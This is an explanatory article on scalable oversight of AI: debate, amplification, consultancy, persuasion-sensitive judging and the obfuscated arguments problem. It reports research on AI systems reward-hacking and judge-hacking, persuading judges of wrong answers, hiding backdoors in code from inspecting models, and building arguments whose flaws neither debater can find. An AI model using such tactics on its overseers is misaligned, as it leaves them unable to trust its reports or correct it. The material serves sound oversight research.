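# Choosing AI oversight methods that do not depend on persuading a judge

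## How AI systems are overseen by argument

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Its two best-known proposals, debate and amplification, come from papers that OpenAI researchers published in 2018. In debate, a person reaches a verdict using opposing arguments written by AI systems, and in amplification, the person uses AI systems' answers to smaller questions. Researchers disagree about whether such verdicts stay reliable as the AI systems become more capable, and about how much effort should go instead into checks whose results arguments cannot change.

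In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on experiments with the method, Michael (2024) gives a typical example of the difficulty. Someone asks an AI system for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so cannot tell which of two drafts is better. Developers still need someone to decide, because they use these verdicts to train models and to choose which outputs to trust. Whoever gives the verdict, whether a human or a model weaker than the one being supervised, is usually called the judge. The judge is often a model because human time is expensive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it natural that developers will use one generation of models to judge the next.

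### From a verdict to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For oversight, the source of the reward matters most.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score clips. It predicted that a person would prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2), where r1 and r2 are the clips' scores. The agent was trained to raise its score. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip, which people recognise on sight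 but cannot easily write a reward for.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the contractors with a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a language model which of two answers better satisfied a written principle, trained a preference model on its choices and used that model's scores as the reward. Kenton and colleagues skipped the preference model. They showed each answer to a small, frozen judge eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave a reward of 0.75.

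Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge. The program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or tests whether it meets a stated constraint, and gives a fixed reward if the check passes and nothing if it fails. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models after pretraining, introduced the name.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy for the true reward unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. They proved that, over all possible ways of behaving, including random ones, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

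When the weakness is a systematic error by the judge, the result is judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that judges tend to reward by mistake. A learned reward model can add errors of its own. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that such a model may be a poor proxy even when people labelled every example correctly.

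RLVR relies on a program to recognise right answers and RLHF relies on a person, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks where neither can. For example, nobody can tell how good a design for a public transit system is by looking it over, and waiting to see how the system performs takes ten years for each data point. A model could instead be trained on something measurable that usually accompanies success, such as users' reported satisfaction, but it might maximise that measure by keeping up false appearances. Debate and amplification are attempts to build a better training signal from judgements that people can make.

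### The same question, debated and decomposed

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates its method with the question of where to go on holiday. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each commit to an answer. Alice chooses Alaska and Bob chooses Bali. They then take turns making short statements to a judge. The judge leans towards Bali, which is warmer, until Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no further statement that it expects to change the judge's mind, or when the debate reaches a length limit. The judge then names the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and both agents, normally copies of a single model, train on the result.

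The points and counterpoints that bear on a question form a tree too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows a single path down it. The judge therefore never gets a full list of considerations, with Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers set side by side. Alice also cannot switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and she loses if she changes her proposal. If both players are strong, each takes the branch that most damages the other's case, so the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot assess a strong program's opening move but can watch two strong programs play the game out and count the score.

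Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI who had tested debate rules with human participants, explained to Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that a debate transcript supports the winning answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms worth raising. She hoped that, after enough debates in training, a model that had learned to win would give correct answers. The finished model could then state its opening answer without a debate each time someone used it.

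In amplification, a team consisting of a human and several copies of the current model answers the holiday question. In Barnes's version of the example, the human asks the copies which climates would suit, what the flights cost and whether the passport is ready. Each copy answers one sub-question, and the human weighs the answers and chooses a destination. The model then trains on the original question paired with the final answer, and so learns to produce the team's answer by itself. When this process repeats, the copies are slightly more capable, so the team can take on harder questions.

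At first the model answers at random, so the human in effect works alone. To save human time, a separate model learns to imitate how the human splits questions and recombines the answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei stress that the team need not be efficient. Even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the single copy can still learn from them.

In amplification, the human deals only with small questions and their answers, but somebody has to think of the right questions. In debate, the opponent does this, which can save many steps. Suppose there are a thousand possible destinations and the judge can compare any two. A debate needs only two moves: Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he names a better one. Amplification has to halve the list repeatedly, about ten times for a thousand places. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage of debate, though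 one that disappears if the module that asks the sub-questions is also trained as an adversary.

Debate rewards a model for convincing the judge, whereas the model in the original version of amplification copies the team's answer and gains nothing by being convincing. This difference may disappear in practice, because Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expected that many applications would instead learn a reward from the team's output and train the model to maximise it. Barnes thought that if there are arguments people wrongly find convincing, they would be a problem for debate and might be one for amplification.

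### Consultancy, the usual baseline

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for testing whether the opponent in a debate contributes anything. A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time, so a judge who learns nothing from the conversation scores 50 per cent. Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, in which a model also makes its case to an evaluator without an opponent.

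In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears both sides, and the sides can rebut each other. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these two effects using double consultancy, where the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer, neither written in reply to the other. Any benefit of debate over double consultancy must come from refutation.

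The coin flip that assigns the sides has a drawback. It can force a consultant to defend an answer that it would never have given, which makes consultancy look weaker than it would be in use, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns. A large advantage for debate over consultancy may therefore owe something to the assignment. (The same paper distinguishes debate before a judge from methods, also called debate, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. Those have no judge to persuade.)

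### The assumption about lying

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest player points to the cat's green eye, and the liar, who has claimed the animal is a dog, has to say that the green is a blade of grass. But grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the narrow rectangle that the honest player has drawn, so the liar has to keep inventing explanations that fit everything said before, while the honest player only has to describe the picture. If lying is harder in this way, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

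The claim that honesty wins is an assumption about judges and debaters. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle a very large class of problems (PSPACE), but the proof requires debaters who play perfectly and a judge that is an algorithm checking the last step without error. They say that whether the claim holds for people in a given setting is an empirical question, and their encouraging results from the cat game came only from informal play. A reader could accept that honesty wins when the subject is a photograph and still doubt that it wins when the subject is a hard moral question.

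"AI Safety via Debate" also gives reasons why people might fall short of the ideal judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. Some questions depend on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, but a debate examines one line of argument at a time. Others involve concepts the judge has never met. The debaters must also be roughly equal in strength, or the stronger one can tell lies that the weaker one cannot expose. Later work identified a further problem called the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

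Amplification similarly assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of a model so that the group does better than one copy, and will notice when a sub-answer is false. The experiments in the 2018 paper did not test this assumption, because a hand-written algorithm replaced the human and the tasks were five small computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a graph.

### Training, acceptance and deployment

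Developers and users rely on a judge's verdict in three ways, and the same mistake has different effects in each. When developers use verdicts to train a model, occasional random errors matter little because they largely average out over many examples. Systematic errors matter much more because they recur, and training reinforces whatever behaviour exploits them.

A person deciding whether to accept a single answer cannot average out errors across many answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that this situation resembles consultancy, in which one model argues without an opponent. They seek a guarantee for each claim that the chance of ever accepting it if it is false stays below a chosen level, whatever the model replies. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule that a model says is free of conflicts. If the schedule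 has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J. One passed check is weak evidence when J is large, but the evidence accumulates with more checks, and the model's explanations affect the decision only through those checks. The guarantee assumes known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly, and someone has to establish both limits for each new task.

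The decision whether to deploy a system concerns all of its behaviour, including outputs nobody has seen yet. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated setting. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an offline datacentre. In the sketch, the developers train the agent through debate and continue this training while the agent is in use. When the agent sends out a research paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

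The decision to deploy then rests on four further claims: that training has come close to the best play the game allows, that such play gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, that this fraction does not grow during deployment, and that errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting. A judge's verdicts on individual answers cannot establish the first or last claim. The second depends on what UK AISI calls good human input, meaning that the human judgements behind the training signal reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that arise. The institute does not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

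## When oversight depends on persuading a judge, and the case for avoiding it

Human judgements are a good basis for training only if they depend on whether an answer is correct, but sometimes they depend on how well someone argued for it. An evaluator can test for this by keeping the answer fixed, changing only how convincingly it is presented, and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, the oversight is judge-mediated, meaning its result depends on a judge's assessment of material that the overseen system, or a system like it, wrote for that judge.

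Presentation here means wording, order, length, tone and apparent confidence. It excludes the answer and the evidence, since a judge who changes their mind on learning a relevant fact is judging as they should. Presentation can improve a verdict, as when a clear explanation helps an engineer recognise correct code. But a system that explains well can also explain wrong answers well, and a judge who relies on the explanation has few other ways to notice the error.

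Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran a version of this test on people. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models debate who was guilty, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring (steering readers by what they meet first), and left the other side's unchanged. Each of 369 people judged one debate. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of the altered debates and the innocent suspect in the other half, so the shift measures how much the rewriting influenced judges, not how accurate their verdicts were.

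The figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary differences in style. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, and the longer versions included an extra supporting reason, which changed the content as well as the style.

### One patch, six ways to check it

Suppose a web server has a security bug that lets an outsider read private files by sending a request containing "../", which means "go up one folder". An AI system writes a patch that deletes "../" from every request and tells the engineer in charge that this fixes the bug. The claim is false, but the engineer does not know that an attacker can send the same characters in an encoded form that the server decodes only after the patch has run.

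In a consultancy, the AI system explains the patch to her and answers her questions, and nobody warns her about encoded requests. If the system rewrites its explanation in a more confident tone and with the vocabulary of a security audit, she may accept a patch she would otherwise have rejected, even though the code hasn't changed. Reading the code as well as the explanation reduces this danger.

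In a debate, a second copy of the system argues that the patch fails. It can name one encoded request that still reaches a private file, but the engineer might side with the more persuasive debater anyway. Her verdict depends less on persuasion if she can check the claim herself. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on training debaters to win, describes debates in which the debaters back factual claims with evidence, such as code that the judge can run. If the engineer sends the encoded request and a private file comes back, she knows the patch fails, whatever either debater says. But she has to choose to run the test, and judges do not always check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in two of five model pairings, the judge's rate of verifying claims dropped by tens of percentage points once a critic joined the transcript.

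A test suite sends the patched server a list of requests and reports a failure if any private file comes back. Nothing the AI system writes about the patch changes the result. But the faulty patch passes if the list doesn't include an encoded request, and persuasion may have influenced which requests were chosen. If the AI system wrote the tests along with the patch, and the engineer approved them because its summary sounded thorough, she made a judge-mediated decision about the tests instead of the patch.

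With a formal proof, a proof checker mechanically confirms that the code satisfies a precise statement for every possible request, encoded or not. A persuasive argument can't get an invalid step past the checker, but someone has to write the statement and decide that it captures what the company wants. Suppose the statement is that the server opens only paths inside the public folder. If a link in that folder points to a private file elsewhere, the server could leak the file even though the proof holds. The difference between what a formal check tests and what people want is called the specification gap, and an AI system could persuade the engineer that there isn't one.

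The company could also run the patched server for a month and count the leaks. Attackers will not read the AI system's explanation, so it cannot affect whether they get in, but it can affect how people interpret the logs. A month without a recorded leak could mean that the patch works, that nobody attacked or that nobody noticed a leak, and an AI system that summarises the logs for the engineer could make it sound obvious that the patch works. This check also reveals a bad patch only after the damage has happened.

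A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activations. Developers might train one to estimate whether the system represents its own claim about the patch as false. This could help expose a false claim, but not if the system represents the claim as true. Rewording the explanation may change the reading, whether or not anyone finds the text convincing, because activations depend on the text the model is processing. Developers can avoid this by taking the reading before the system writes its explanation. They must still decide how high a reading should worry them. If they ask the system about a high reading and accept its excuse, they are relying on persuasion again.

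How much oversight depends on persuasion can therefore vary, and researchers can measure it by how far verdicts move when only the presentation changes. The dependence can also shift from judging the output to choosing a test or interpreting a probe. This can be worthwhile because the engineer can examine a test suite once, with colleagues and without time pressure, and then use it on thousands of patches, whereas she has to assess each explanation afresh. But one mistake about the suite affects every patch.

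### Negative returns to capability

A judge may be sensitive to presentation without getting worse as AI systems improve. Let q(D, J) be the chance that the verdict is right when the debaters have capability D and the judge has capability J. Returns to capability are negative when q falls as D rises and J stays fixed. For example, if the engineer judges 80 of 100 patches correctly when weaker models argue, and 70 of 100 equally difficult patches correctly when stronger models argue, returns are negative over that range. They may be positive over another range, so a result for today's models may not hold for later ones.

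The comparison also has to hold fixed which answers the systems defend. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, show why with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The judge would therefore score above 90 per cent without checking anything, and would score higher with a more accurate model.

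Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much more reward an agent gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If the judge gives probability 0.8 to an honest agent's answer and 0.6 to a lying agent's answer, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. If that difference shrinks as agents become more capable, the protocol rewards honesty less.

Oversight can also fail more often as models become more capable, even when no persuasion is involved. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models hide backdoors in programs while other models inspected the code with comments removed. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. The inspector was no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. A fall in the overseer's success rate therefore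 doesn't by itself show that arguments have become more convincing.

### Results that resemble negative returns

Judges sometimes do worse with a protocol than without it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The debaters' capability did not vary, so neither result shows how q changes with D. A judge could be less accurate after any debate than alone, but lose less accuracy as the debaters improve.

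A method's advantage over consultancy can shrink even as both improve. Suppose that stronger models raise the judge's accuracy from 75 to 78 per cent in debate and from 55 to 65 per cent in consultancy. Debate's lead then drops from 20 points to 13. A large lead over consultancy, meanwhile, may not show that a method helps the judge much. In a small experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, which used 100 questions and one judge model, the judge favoured true answers less with consultancy than with no help.

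Verdicts can also get worse as training goes on. Kenton and colleagues found that when a model trained without an opponent, the frozen judge's verdicts became less and less accurate, whereas with debate they stayed stable for much longer. Training length is a separate variable from capability, because a model can learn one judge's weaknesses without getting better at anything else.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example from training small models on school maths problems. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of new answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. In another pairing, the judge accepted a solution that set out each step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A researcher looking for negative returns would have to train models of different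 capability against the same judge for the same length of time and compare the verdicts.

### If the judge improves too

Developers who use models as judges can replace them with better ones, so J may rise along with D. For small changes, the effect on the verdicts is roughly

Δq ≈ (∂q/∂D) ΔD + (∂q/∂J) ΔJ.

When returns are negative, the first term is below zero, but an improvement in the judge may outweigh it. Verdicts could then keep getting more accurate in practice, even though any given judge becomes less accurate as debaters get stronger.

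It may not be enough for the judge to improve as fast as the debaters. Engels and colleagues give both sides ratings like those of chess players, so that the chance of successful oversight is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_D − E_J)/400)),

where E_D is the overseen system's rating at evading oversight and E_J is the overseer's rating at preventing this. They model each rating as a straight line that rises with general capability between a floor and a ceiling. If both systems gain the same amount of general capability and the evader's line is steeper, oversight gets worse although the gap between them is unchanged. The evader's line was steeper in the backdoor game. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the debaters' line was flat and the judge's line rose.

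Wang tried to find out whether a judge's own ability or its lead over the model being trained determines how thoroughly the model learns to fool it. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were usually harder to fool by the end. But the study had only twelve pairings of model and judge, too few to rule out the judge's lead as the explanation.

A better judge might even reverse the direction of the effect. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an article calling for experiments on how people judge AI systems' arguments, describes debate as an amplifier that would make judges more accurate if their ability is above some threshold and reinforce their biases if it is below. In terms of q, more capable debaters might help a strong judge and harm a weak one. The article presents this threshold as an intuition that could be wrong.

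The best protocol may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI consultants settle their differences step by step. With the same consultants, the collaborative format beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for two stronger judges. A protocol chosen from an experiment with one judge could therefore be the wrong choice for a later judge.

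Someone also has to establish that a stronger judge is trustworthy. Engels and colleagues analyse nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If three steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, all three succeed about 73 per cent of the time. For a gap of 400 rating points in general capability, Engels and colleagues estimate overall success at 51.7 per cent for debate and 10.0 per cent for the backdoor game.

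Unlike AI debaters, human judges cannot be upgraded to a new model each year. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several people, giving more weight to better judges, and training judges, all of which could raise J. It is uncertain how far these measures can keep up as debaters improve.

### The argument for moving effort

The argument for moving research effort from judge-mediated oversight to other checks has five premises:

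1. Verdicts are only as good as the judge.
2. Greater capability helps the misleading side more than the honest side.
3. Changes to the protocol do not restore the balance.
4. Other methods exist whose errors do not grow in the same way, and these methods cover the tasks that matter.
5. Effort moved to these methods gains more than it loses.

The first three premises imply that verdicts will get worse as debaters improve and that redesigning debates will not prevent it. That would not be enough to justify moving effort away from debate, because debate may still be the only method available for some work. And a researcher who expects debate to remain accurate might still want better proofs or probes as a backup.

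If verdicts are only as good as the judge, a debater who exposes a flaw achieves nothing unless the judge recognises it as a flaw. The judge need not know the answer in advance. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* counters that a judge can check reasoning they could never have produced, so debate may reach correct answers far beyond the judge's unaided ability. An honest debater can also point out the judge's biases, and a judge willing to correct them may decide better.

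Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A judge who has never heard of a "left adjoint" can still see that if left adjoints are unique and a certain object is a left adjoint, then that object is unique. They expected this example to leave readers uneasy, because people may be bad at checking statements full of words they do not understand. The relevant experiments give judges questions that have known answers but that the judges cannot answer alone, and compare their accuracy with and without the debate. When the debate fails, a judge who admits ignorance is much less dangerous than one who accepts a lie.

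Capability may favour the misleading side because a liar needs only one false argument that nobody can refute, and a more capable system can search through more arguments to find one. A defender of debate can answer that both debaters are copies of one model, so any skill that helps one construct a lie also helps the other expose it. If lying is also harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues assume, the honest side keeps its advantage.

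The most direct evidence comes from experiments that make the debaters stronger while keeping the judge fixed. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that in debate, agents better at persuading the judge also gained more from defending the truth, whereas consultancy showed no significant trend. A failure to find obfuscated arguments is informative only if the experiment could have detected them, which requires questions hard enough to give a dishonest debater a chance. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did not find such arguments to be a significant problem, but its debaters quoted from a text and the judge could question them. It recommends watching for the problem on harder questions. Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, has since written that follow-up experiments were too underpowered to detect it.

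New rules for debate can block a known trick, but a capable debater may find another. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of a post on experiments with human debaters, describes how the researchers fixed several problems by changing the rules but had no fix for obfuscated arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, explains one source of the difficulty. An AI system may be able to check a piece of reasoning in a few steps, but the version a person could check may be far too long to write out. The debaters can then explore only a small part of that longer version, which leaves room for obfuscated arguments.

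Some people think better rules can restore the balance. They cite prover–estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced. In this form of debate, an honest player can win against any incorrect argument by a dishonest opponent. Kenton and colleagues also found that one more round of debate could make up for a weaker judge, so the right design may preserve accuracy as the gap between debaters and judge grows.

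In prover–estimator debate, one player breaks a question into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. The first player then picks a probability to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. The result about honest players is theoretical, and for the protocol to be useful as well as safe, the arguments must meet a condition called stability. Proofs like this are one kind of evidence on whether protocol changes work. The other is training runs in which models try hard to exploit the new rules, which can reveal drawbacks that a proof does not. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly.

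The case for other methods is that an AI system can tailor an explanation to the judge who will read it, while a test suite has the same gaps whoever reads the explanation, and people can look for those gaps in advance. A sceptic would reply that a more capable system will find the gaps in a test suite, a formal statement or a probe just as it finds a judge's weaknesses. Many of the most important decisions, such as whether a research plan is wise or a policy is fair, also have no test to run, and any outcome comes too late to help.

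Whether errors grow in the same way depends on how often each method accepts bad work when more capable systems are trying to get past it. A high pass rate is not enough, since the successful backdoors in Engels and colleagues' game passed all the original programs' tests. Whether the methods cover enough depends on which tasks people will give AI systems and how much of each task a test, proof or outcome can settle without a judge. Counting only tasks that already have such checks would overstate coverage.

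Even if all this favours the alternatives, moving effort to them could be a mistake. Developers will probably keep using judges wherever no other reward is available, so the faults of judges will shape AI systems whether or not safety researchers study them. Companies already have commercial reasons to build better tests and verifiers, so another safety researcher may achieve more by working on judges.

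Evidence on this last premise can only be indirect, such as how developers train their models, how many people already work on each method, what recent work has achieved, and how long the next advance is likely to take. Effort also divides less cleanly than the argument implies, because the same research can serve both sides. Liu and colleagues note that a program checking answers may accept work that does not do what people intended, and that an opponent in a debate could point out the missed requirement. For the faulty patch, a debater could tell the engineer to add encoded requests to the test suite.

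## Obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can locate

A debater can expose a flaw only if it can find it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it weakens the defence of debate that two copies of one model are evenly matched, because two copies that are equally good at finding errors can both miss the one that matters.

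### Debates about physics problems

The debaters argued over physics problems, such as one about icebergs and another about a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano report that the first judges, hired through an online platform, often paid little attention or reasoned badly. The researchers therefore kept only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

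At first dishonest debaters relied on familiar tricks, such as dodging questions or using a vague phrase and deciding later what it had meant. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. Each side had to set out its case as separate claims, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim at a time. A debater could also cross-examine a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy did not know which claim the debate had since moved to, so it could not adjust its answers to suit. (People cannot be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part stood in.)

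Under these rules an argument is shaped like a tree. The answer is at the top, each claim rests on smaller claims below it, and the claims at the bottom are simple enough for the judge to decide. If the answer is wrong, either one of the bottom claims is false or some claim does not follow from those beneath it. In the dishonest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, there seemed to be no easier way to find the flaw than to check every claim. Nobody could tell at the early branches which half of the tree contained the flaw.

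The honest trees were also long. Two already had about 30 claims each when less than half of each tree had been written out. At the bottom of the trees, the two sides' probabilities were close, and the largest gap was roughly 100 per cent against 96. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

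As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had studied. They gave worked examples but no success rate, and they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had easier ways to confuse matters. The experiments therefore give good reason to think such arguments exist in ordinary language, but they don't show how often a trained AI system would use them.

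### Why the two sides look the same to the judge

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the judge's position with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. Suppose two debaters argue about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater runs a test that identifies composite numbers without finding their factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if they could always tell which one, they could narrow the range until they found a factor, and no known method does that for a number this large.

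The honest debater can only say "one of these claims is wrong, but I don't know which", and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. As each side breaks its argument into smaller steps, the judge keeps hearing one debater call a step correct and the other say it has a small chance of being wrong. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest one, so a judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong in either.

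Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments are clearly different in kind, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof. They saw no equally clear difference in the physics debates. An expert may feel that an argument's approach is needlessly messy, but that feeling comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a layperson.

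### Which arguments random checks can support

If neither debater knows where the flaw is, the judge can do little better than check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check 20. If one step is false, the judge has a 2 per cent chance (20/1,000) of finding it. If 100 steps are false, the judge has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one.

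If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, the judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Following the argument down its tree does not improve the odds. A tree that divides in two ten times has 1,024 claims at the bottom, so a debater who has to guess at every division has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a single false claim.

A judge can therefore trust two kinds of argument: those short enough to check almost completely, and robust ones, whose conclusions stay true unless many steps are false. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind. This matters for deployment as well as training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what UK AISI's case for trusting a system trained by debate would require, and lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements not yet met.

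### What bounded debaters can prove

Early hopes for debate were much higher, and we can measure how far they fell using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The original result covered PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. Cross-examination extended the result to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check, even if that proof is exponentially long. For a question 100 symbols long, the proof might have 2^100 steps, about a million trillion trillion.

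Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the one false step in such a proof. Nobody expected real AI systems to have that power, but researchers hoped models would learn shortcuts and could show a judge selected parts of a huge argument without working through all of it. Obfuscated arguments suggest that a model with a shortcut to the answer may still be unable to find the error in another debater's argument.

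Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have ordinary power, people can trust only answers in a class called MA. These answers have proofs short enough to write out in full, and the checker may choose at random what to check. But debate contributes little if we have enough computing power to go through the whole proof, because each debater could write out its entire proof and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read it for mistakes.

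An expert can have good reason to be 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write an argument in which a layperson could verify every step. Much of that confidence comes from experience and concepts the layperson lacks. The same could be true of a model that has learned from a large amount of data to recognise good answers.

### Amplification without a liar

Amplification, in which a person combines a model's answers to smaller questions, relies on factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by dividing it into parts that can be worked on separately. The research organisation Ought began testing this idea on people in 2018. In one early experiment, programmers took turns working on a problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person.

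The difficulty arises when the person divides a question into smaller ones that the model cannot answer. If the model gives a plausible guess to each, the person may combine the guesses into a wrong answer. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, the result can look exactly like a good division that led to the right answer, unless someone unpacks the whole tree of sub-questions. This can happen even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone, because a well-meaning person can choose the wrong sub-questions and the model can answer them as well as it can.

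An adversary makes the problem worse because it can divide the argument in whatever way best hides the flaw. But removing the adversary, or telling the judge to ignore rhetoric, would not make a large and fragile argument easier to check.

### Writing out every step

The first theoretical reply was doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023. It does not skip most of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates it with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes instructions for reviewing the studies, and some of these instructions call for judgement, such as leaving out any study with clear methodological flaws.

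One debater, Alice, carries out the instructions and records every step, including her prediction of what a human judge would say about each study. The other debater, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step, and Alice wins if it is correct. Even if the review called for 5,000 judgements, a person would make at most one of them.

"Doubly efficient" means that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is, and that the honest debater does only slightly more work than the task itself requires. Alice has to write every step in a form that a person could judge, and both debaters can predict those judgements, so she cannot hide an error behind a question that nobody can answer.

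The drawback is how much Alice has to write. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that for a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

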